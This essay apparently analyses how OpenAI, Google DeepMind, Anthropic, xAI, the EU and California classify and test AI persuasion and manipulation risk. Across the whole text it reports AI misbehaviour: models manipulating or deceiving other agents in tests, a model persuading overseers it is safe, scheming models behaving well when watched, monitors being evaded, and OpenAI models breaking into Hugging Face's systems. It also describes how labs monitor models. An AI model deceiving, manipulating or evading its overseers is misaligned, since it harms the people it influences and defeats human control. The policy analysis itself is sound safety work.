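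The remaining requirement is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz found no other technical explanation for dropping persuasion, so he inferred that this was the reason. He grants that the criterion has a sensible purpose, since a company can worry less about harms that society can deal with after they start. But he thinks persuasion could be impossible to undo once it has begun, because the people who would have to undo it "would be persuaded not to". An AI at the critical level could even persuade people that it was not at that level, and might do the same to other AIs. He expects the problem to start well below the critical level.

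OpenAI can partly answer his argument with the experiments. Since the effect of a single conversation mostly fades, people would not stay persuaded for long without further contact, and those who never talked to the AI could still object. His argument is much stronger for an AI that people consult every day, because it can renew its influence before the effect fades. It is stronger still if the same AI advises the people responsible for overseeing it.

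OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement also supports Mowshowitz's case. The company tracks self-improvement because it could cause a rapid acceleration that is hard to follow and that existing oversight might not catch in time, and it describes this risk as only "potentially irremediable". The harm isn't immediate, but it would be hard to remedy because it could overwhelm the people who would have to respond. Mowshowitz says much the same about persuasion. The two risks differ in how likely this is, and experts disagree about both, but if the possibility is enough for self-improvement to meet this criterion, it should be enough for persuasion too.

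Together, the criteria give OpenAI a defensible reason not to track persuasion, mainly because nobody has a good test for dangerous persuasion. But they don't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of the Research Categories.

### Reactions

Mowshowitz had considered the persuasion category one of the best features of the 2023 framework, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked. He accepts that many everyday problems with persuasive AI need a response from society. But he thinks no such response could cope with an AI at the critical level, and he doesn't think OpenAI should leave the high level to society either. In his view, OpenAI is worried about harms that are "mundane and reversible" and wrongly assumes that future ones will be too. He writes that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to measure risks long before they become problems.

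He also prompted o3, OpenAI's own model, to assess the company's argument. The output described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. This is weak evidence, since models' answers often lean towards the view of the person asking.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected several different worries from other critics for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other organisations, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. These concerns are real, but most would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if AI persuasion became common. They are reasons for some kind of protection, which OpenAI could say its usage rules are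 meant to provide.

Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools to counter manipulated content, called "downgrading deception" a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. He treated persuasion and deception as the same thing, as the 2023 framework nearly did. Version 2 still covers deception that a model uses to defeat its safeguards. His criticism applies to AI that deceives voters or customers, which Version 2 does not cover.

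Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. The timing now looks somewhat more worrying, because within about a year AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were out-persuading experts in experiments. But OpenAI kept its cybersecurity category even when it became inconvenient. When it suspected in August 2026 that Astra had reached the critical level, it paused many of its own workloads until they met stricter security requirements. Dropping persuasion may have spared OpenAI a similar burden, but no public evidence shows that this was the motive.

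An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Fortune anonymously, defended the change and thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the company's terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. This is the best short defence of the decision, and it is consistent with the difficulty of measuring persuasion risk. But it applies better to OpenAI's customers than to the AI itself, because terms of service do not restrain a model that manipulates people on its own initiative.

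Stein-Perlman agreed that dropping persuasion "seems right". He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but much less about AI changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus. The field evidence mostly supports his ranking. Attempts to move mass opinion have had little visible success, and they provide little evidence about the danger of an AI that misleads a few overseers.

But his defence depends on OpenAI handling manipulation and deception well somewhere else, and he doubts that it does. He writes that the company has no real plan for models that undermine their safeguards, and that this Research Category seems unconnected to the framework's section on misaligned models. He also thinks behavioural tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could behave well whenever it might be in a test. If he is right, OpenAI removed the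 less important half of its persuasion category but lacks adequate protection against the rest.

### Harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework

A year later, OpenAI again addressed persuasion in an official document, under another name. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework operates alongside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

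The new framework covers four risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risk from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The definition is narrower than the 2023 category in one respect, because honest persuasion that informs people's reasoning doesn't seem to distort their behaviour.

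| Document | Harm it is concerned with | Status of persuasion | Levels for persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Death or severe harm to many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | One of four tracked risks | Four |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Excluded | None |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident | Covered as harmful manipulation | None |

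Little has changed in practice, as the last column shows. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but gives no tiers, threshold or tests for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new. It also estimates the likelihood and severity of the other risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

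OpenAI divided persuasion risk into four levels in 2023, but in 2026 it had no tiers for harmful manipulation. The old levels were vague, and the company may have had good reason to abandon them, but the lack of a replacement is odd because by then it also had several large experiments to work from. OpenAI reviews the tiers for each risk when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so for harmful manipulation it has nothing specific to check a model against.

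OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release and other system-wide measures may work better against manipulation than tests before release. This is plausible for influence operations, because a test can't reveal who will misuse a model or how large an audience they will find, whereas the company can see what its customers ask for. Anthropic found influence operations this way. Monitoring is much less useful against a model that gives subtly bad advice to a trusted user, because each message may look like ordinary help. Monitoring after release also starts too late to protect people who use a model inside the company before then, and a hostile AI may most want to influence those people. OpenAI says the new framework applies to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading its oversight.

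OpenAI covers deception in more detail, under loss of control. At the lowest tier, a model deceives people only in narrow situations where its instructions strongly encourage deception. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the highest tier, monitors can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to escape human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory too, but testers can at least use them to decide what to look for. However, the tiers are about hiding from overseers and don't mention persuading them.

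Testing the missing ability seems feasible. Researchers could give the staff of a simulated company an AI assistant that works reliably for several weeks and then recommends weakening a safeguard for plausible but bad reasons. A second group would get the same recommendation in a memo from a colleague they had never met. If far more people followed the assistant, the difference would measure how much influence the AI had gained by being useful, which a 14-minute conversation can't show. A third group, required to have two people check the recommendation independently, would show how well this obvious precaution works.

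### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has since said that it will change the Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress, but OpenAI's own post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says only that the company "will evolve" the framework. The post's two main reasons are that in July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that there was early evidence that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity.

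The post does not mention persuasion. It covers containing models during training, monitoring their actions and improving their behaviour. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

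Most of these are actions that leave a record, such as copying a file. Manipulation is harder to recognise because the same words can be honest advice or part of a plan, and Garrabrant doubted that anyone could distinguish the two by looking inside the AI. OpenAI lists deception among the misaligned behaviours that concern it and says it is training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. This training could make a persuader safer for its developers, but it doesn't test how the persuader treats its audience.

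OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the framework by mid-November 2026. In September, it was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra, and its *Safety* page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment, including containment, alignment and monitoring. Persuasion therefore remains outside the Tracked Categories and the Research Categories.

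OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, with its strictest prohibitions unchanged. The spec now centres on five values, including honesty and supporting people's ability to make their own decisions. If a model predicts that someone would change their mind after more thought, it may help them think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision they have already made.

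In one of the Model Spec's examples of political personalisation, a user who has previously described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should explain what supporters and critics of the decision say, without silently slanting its answer towards the user's party. This is a sensible rule for an assistant with a long memory of its users, and an honest persuader could follow something like it by giving everyone the evidence on both sides. But like the rest of the Model Spec, it governs how the model behaves and doesn't help OpenAI measure how far the model could shift that user's views if it tried.

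## Other official risk assessments: Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European Union

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Within six months, the European Union and Google DeepMind had each put harmful manipulation on their risk lists, and California had passed a law that leaves it out. These classifications record judgements about which harms count, how likely they are and what a developer could do about them, so a change to a list doesn't show that the models became more or less dangerous.

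### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's safety policy sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced one for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, and the current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps it. A model reaches this level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified, and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale.

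Under this wording, a model that changed what people told a survey but not what they did would not qualify. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the harm that human propagandists already do doesn't count either. The harm does not have to include deaths, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists economic, physical, psychological and societal harms, including damage to democracy. Google DeepMind puts no figure on "severe", so its threshold can cover harms that OpenAI's definition leaves out, but the company also has more freedom to decide when a model has reached that threshold.

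Google DeepMind also distinguishes the harm that manipulation does to someone's ability to reason and decide for themselves from the harm that results, and counts only the latter towards the threshold. So despite its name, the category depends more on the results of a model's influence than on whether that influence was fair.

The threshold covers people misusing a model. The framework deals with a model that deceives its overseers on its own initiative under misalignment, where the company looks for stealth and for the model's awareness of its own situation. Google DeepMind says a misaligned model could cause severe harm by sabotaging decisions, code or research. But the stealth tests check whether a model can do things like break rules without getting caught, not whether it could talk a manager into a bad decision.

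If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind recommends "security level 2+", which is meant to prevent theft by insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The company considers more expensive security unjustified because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. However, it recommends the same level for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks.

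Before releasing the model outside Google, the company would also have to write a safety case and have it approved. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company can consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense when estimating how much harm one more release would add, but it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

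No such approval is needed for use inside Google, although the rule does cover high-risk internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The omission is serious if the most dangerous targets for a persuader are the people who run AI companies, since they may use a model for months before the public does.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. It set them for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. It still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and warns that the threshold may change substantially.

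### How Google DeepMind tests for it

When the company announced the threshold, a representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The main one is similar to its study of manipulative tactics with 10,101 people, but smaller. To test Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers recruited 610 people in the UK. They had 421 of them talk to the model, which they had instructed to persuade participants of a particular position and given a list of optional manipulative tactics. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, and whether they would donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

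Because the tactics were optional, a model could score well by making good, honest arguments. The test therefore measures how persuasive a model is when it is allowed to manipulate, rather than manipulation itself. An honest AI persuasive enough to change national policy would probably trigger the same warning as a dishonest one.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, even when told only to help someone reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no sign that this made it more effective. The results were not close to the alert threshold, which the company sets somewhat below the Critical Capability Level to give itself time to prepare.

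Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs, compared with a non-AI baseline of reading flashcards, was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and again below the alert threshold. At that ratio, if 20% of the people who read flashcards had changed their view, 47% of those who talked to the model would have. If only 5% of the readers had, 16% of the model's users would have.

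This number is hard to interpret. Neither report's text gives the odds ratio that would trigger an alert or explains how an odds ratio would translate into severe harm. The figure probably exaggerates what AI adds in one respect, because it compares AI with flashcards, and a campaign without AI could hire canvassers, who are more persuasive. But measuring a single conversation could greatly underestimate the influence of an assistant that someone uses every day.

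Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports no separate manipulation test. The company judged the model unlikely to reach any threshold because it had no meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers. Relying on this comparison is riskier for persuasion than for most abilities. OpenAI's further training made GPT-4o considerably more persuasive, apparently without making it any larger. A company that relies mainly on general benchmarks to decide whether to retest could miss such a change.

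Google's newest model came with a much longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that the company cannot rule out that the model has reached various thresholds. He doesn't name them there, so the remark isn't evidence about manipulation in particular. He also complains that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. An odds ratio without a published limit has the same problem.

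### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it describes the duties of companies with the most advanced models only in general terms. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of a more detailed code, which they call a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The relevant part is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which appeared on 10 July 2025.

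The chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition stresses long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

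This definition fits the possible catastrophes better than most alternatives because it covers both an AI that quietly misleads a minister and one that floods social media. OpenAI's 2026 definition uses some of the same wording, but its examples are all coordinated campaigns, such as election interference.

The Code's first commitment is to adopt a framework for managing systemic risks. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, signatories must also develop scenarios of how each risk could occur. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says a company then estimates the likelihood and severity of the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company reduces the risk and reassesses it until it is acceptable.

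The Code also requires companies to define measurable tiers for the four named risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. Google DeepMind's threshold is an attempt at such a tier. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote partly to comply with the Code, has no such tiers for manipulation. That does not seem to meet the requirement, even if good tiers are hard to write.

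Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and some smaller companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What the AI Act itself requires

A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the Act's articles don't list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that every such provider must assess, so a company that hasn't signed the Code can more easily argue that its model poses no such risk.

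The Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, it has been illegal to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, if the resulting decision causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Harm to one person can be enough, so an AI that manipulates someone into handing over their savings could break this rule while falling far below Google DeepMind's threshold.

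An honest persuader should fall outside the ban, because giving people accurate evidence does not impair their ability to decide. It might still face other duties, because the Act treats as high-risk any AI system meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. A chatbot campaigning in a referendum on AI limits would probably count as high-risk, while one that lobbied ministers probably would not.

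### Anthropic

Anthropic has treated persuasion as a danger worth studying but has not set a threshold for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, covers twelve such policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2 of that policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The policy's thresholds dealt with weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version does not appear to add a threshold for persuasion or manipulation.

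Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, do treat manipulation as a behaviour to watch for. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, describes a test in which several AIs interacted and Claude, instructed to pursue one narrow goal, was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants. This is evidence of the model's propensity to manipulate, but it doesn't show how effectively the model could persuade a voter. Outside researchers later provided some data on that by testing the same model against professional canvassers.

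Anthropic's own policy leaves out persuasion, so no level of persuasiveness triggers the policy's safeguards. The company still has to assess harmful manipulation because it signed the EU's Code. It also looks for influence operations among its customers after releasing a model, which is how it found the campaigns in Kenya, Bangladesh and elsewhere.

### xAI and a game about code words

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It warns that models with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could produce large-scale disinformation or "erode societal epistemology", roughly a society's ability to work out what is true. Few company documents name this harm so directly.

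The test is much simpler than the risk it is meant to assess. In MakeMeSay, a game developed by OpenAI, one model tries to get another to say a secret code word within 15 turns. The first model can't use the word, and it loses if the other guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concludes that a model that does badly at such a simple game doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

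That conclusion doesn't follow, because getting a model to say "kite" doesn't change what it believes, and a model that fails to trick another model may still do well with people, as o3 did in MindGames. The low score could also reflect unwillingness to manipulate. In a separate test of how often models lie under pressure, Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases and Grok 4 in 43%, so the newer model may have become less inclined to deceive. The game can't distinguish unwillingness from inability, and only inability would reassure someone worried about a stolen copy.

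### California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, does not count manipulation of the public as a catastrophic risk. Its definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

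The listed crimes include theft by false pretences, so an AI that defrauded people of a billion dollars on its own could qualify. However many people died, an AI that a government used to persuade its citizens to go to war would not qualify.

California requires a company to report an incident to the state if its model deceives the company to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This requirement doesn't cover deception in tests designed to provoke it. California's rules cover deception of overseers but not persuasion of the public, which is much the same division OpenAI made in 2025.

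### Why the classifications differ

| Body | Date | Main concern | Severity required | Consequence of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Deception that undermines safeguards; persuasion excluded | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None for persuasion |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025, revised April 2026 | Manipulation, tested by measuring persuasion | "Severe scale", with no figure | Stronger security, and a safety case before external release |
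| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Manipulation, through persuasion, deception or targeting | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | In force February 2025 | Manipulation and deception | Significant harm, even to one person | The practice is illegal |
| Anthropic | Policy rewritten February 2026 | Manipulation and deception, as monitored behaviours | No threshold | None specific to persuasion |
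| xAI | April 2026 | Manipulation | Large-scale disinformation or damage to public reasoning | None stated in the system card |
| California | September 2025 | Deception of developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | Report the incident to the state |

Companies and governments could agree on what an AI had done and still classify it differently. Suppose a political party spends three years using AI to convince a third of a country that its courts are corrupt. The government then ignores a ruling against it, and few people object. Nobody dies and no market crashes. OpenAI's 2025 definition and California's don't cover this. The EU's Code does, because its definition includes damage to democratic processes. Google DeepMind's threshold might, depending on what the company means by "severe".

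The three years also matter, because California's requirement of a single incident excludes harm that accumulates. OpenAI may have dropped persuasion for a similar reason. Google DeepMind also thinks manipulation is slow and that society can respond, but it treats this as a reason for less stringent security, not for ignoring the risk. Its approach seems better, because slow harm leaves time to respond only if somebody is measuring it.

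None of the companies has a good test, and they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Google DeepMind set a provisional threshold and started running experiments with people. OpenAI has set no tiers, and Anthropic held off from making commitments. xAI used a game and was more reassured by the result than it should have been. A bad test can be worse than none if it leads a company to believe its model is harmless. But one advantage of a provisional threshold over waiting is that outsiders can criticise it, and Google DeepMind would make this much easier by publishing the odds ratio that would worry it.

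These documents provide little support for premise 2 of the objection, that deception and manipulation mainly need the same modelling as persuasion. The EU's Code groups persuasion and deception because they can lead to the same harm, not because they require the same skill. Google DeepMind and xAI test manipulation separately from deception of overseers, and they would have little reason to do so if one test's result reliably predicted the other's.

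An AI that tried to convince ministers to restrain AI development would be trying to influence the high-stakes decision-makers that the Code is meant to protect. Honesty would count in its favour, since accurate evidence doesn't distort anyone's beliefs. But Google DeepMind's framework would also require the company to decide whether the result was harmful, and the company would be one of those facing the restraints.
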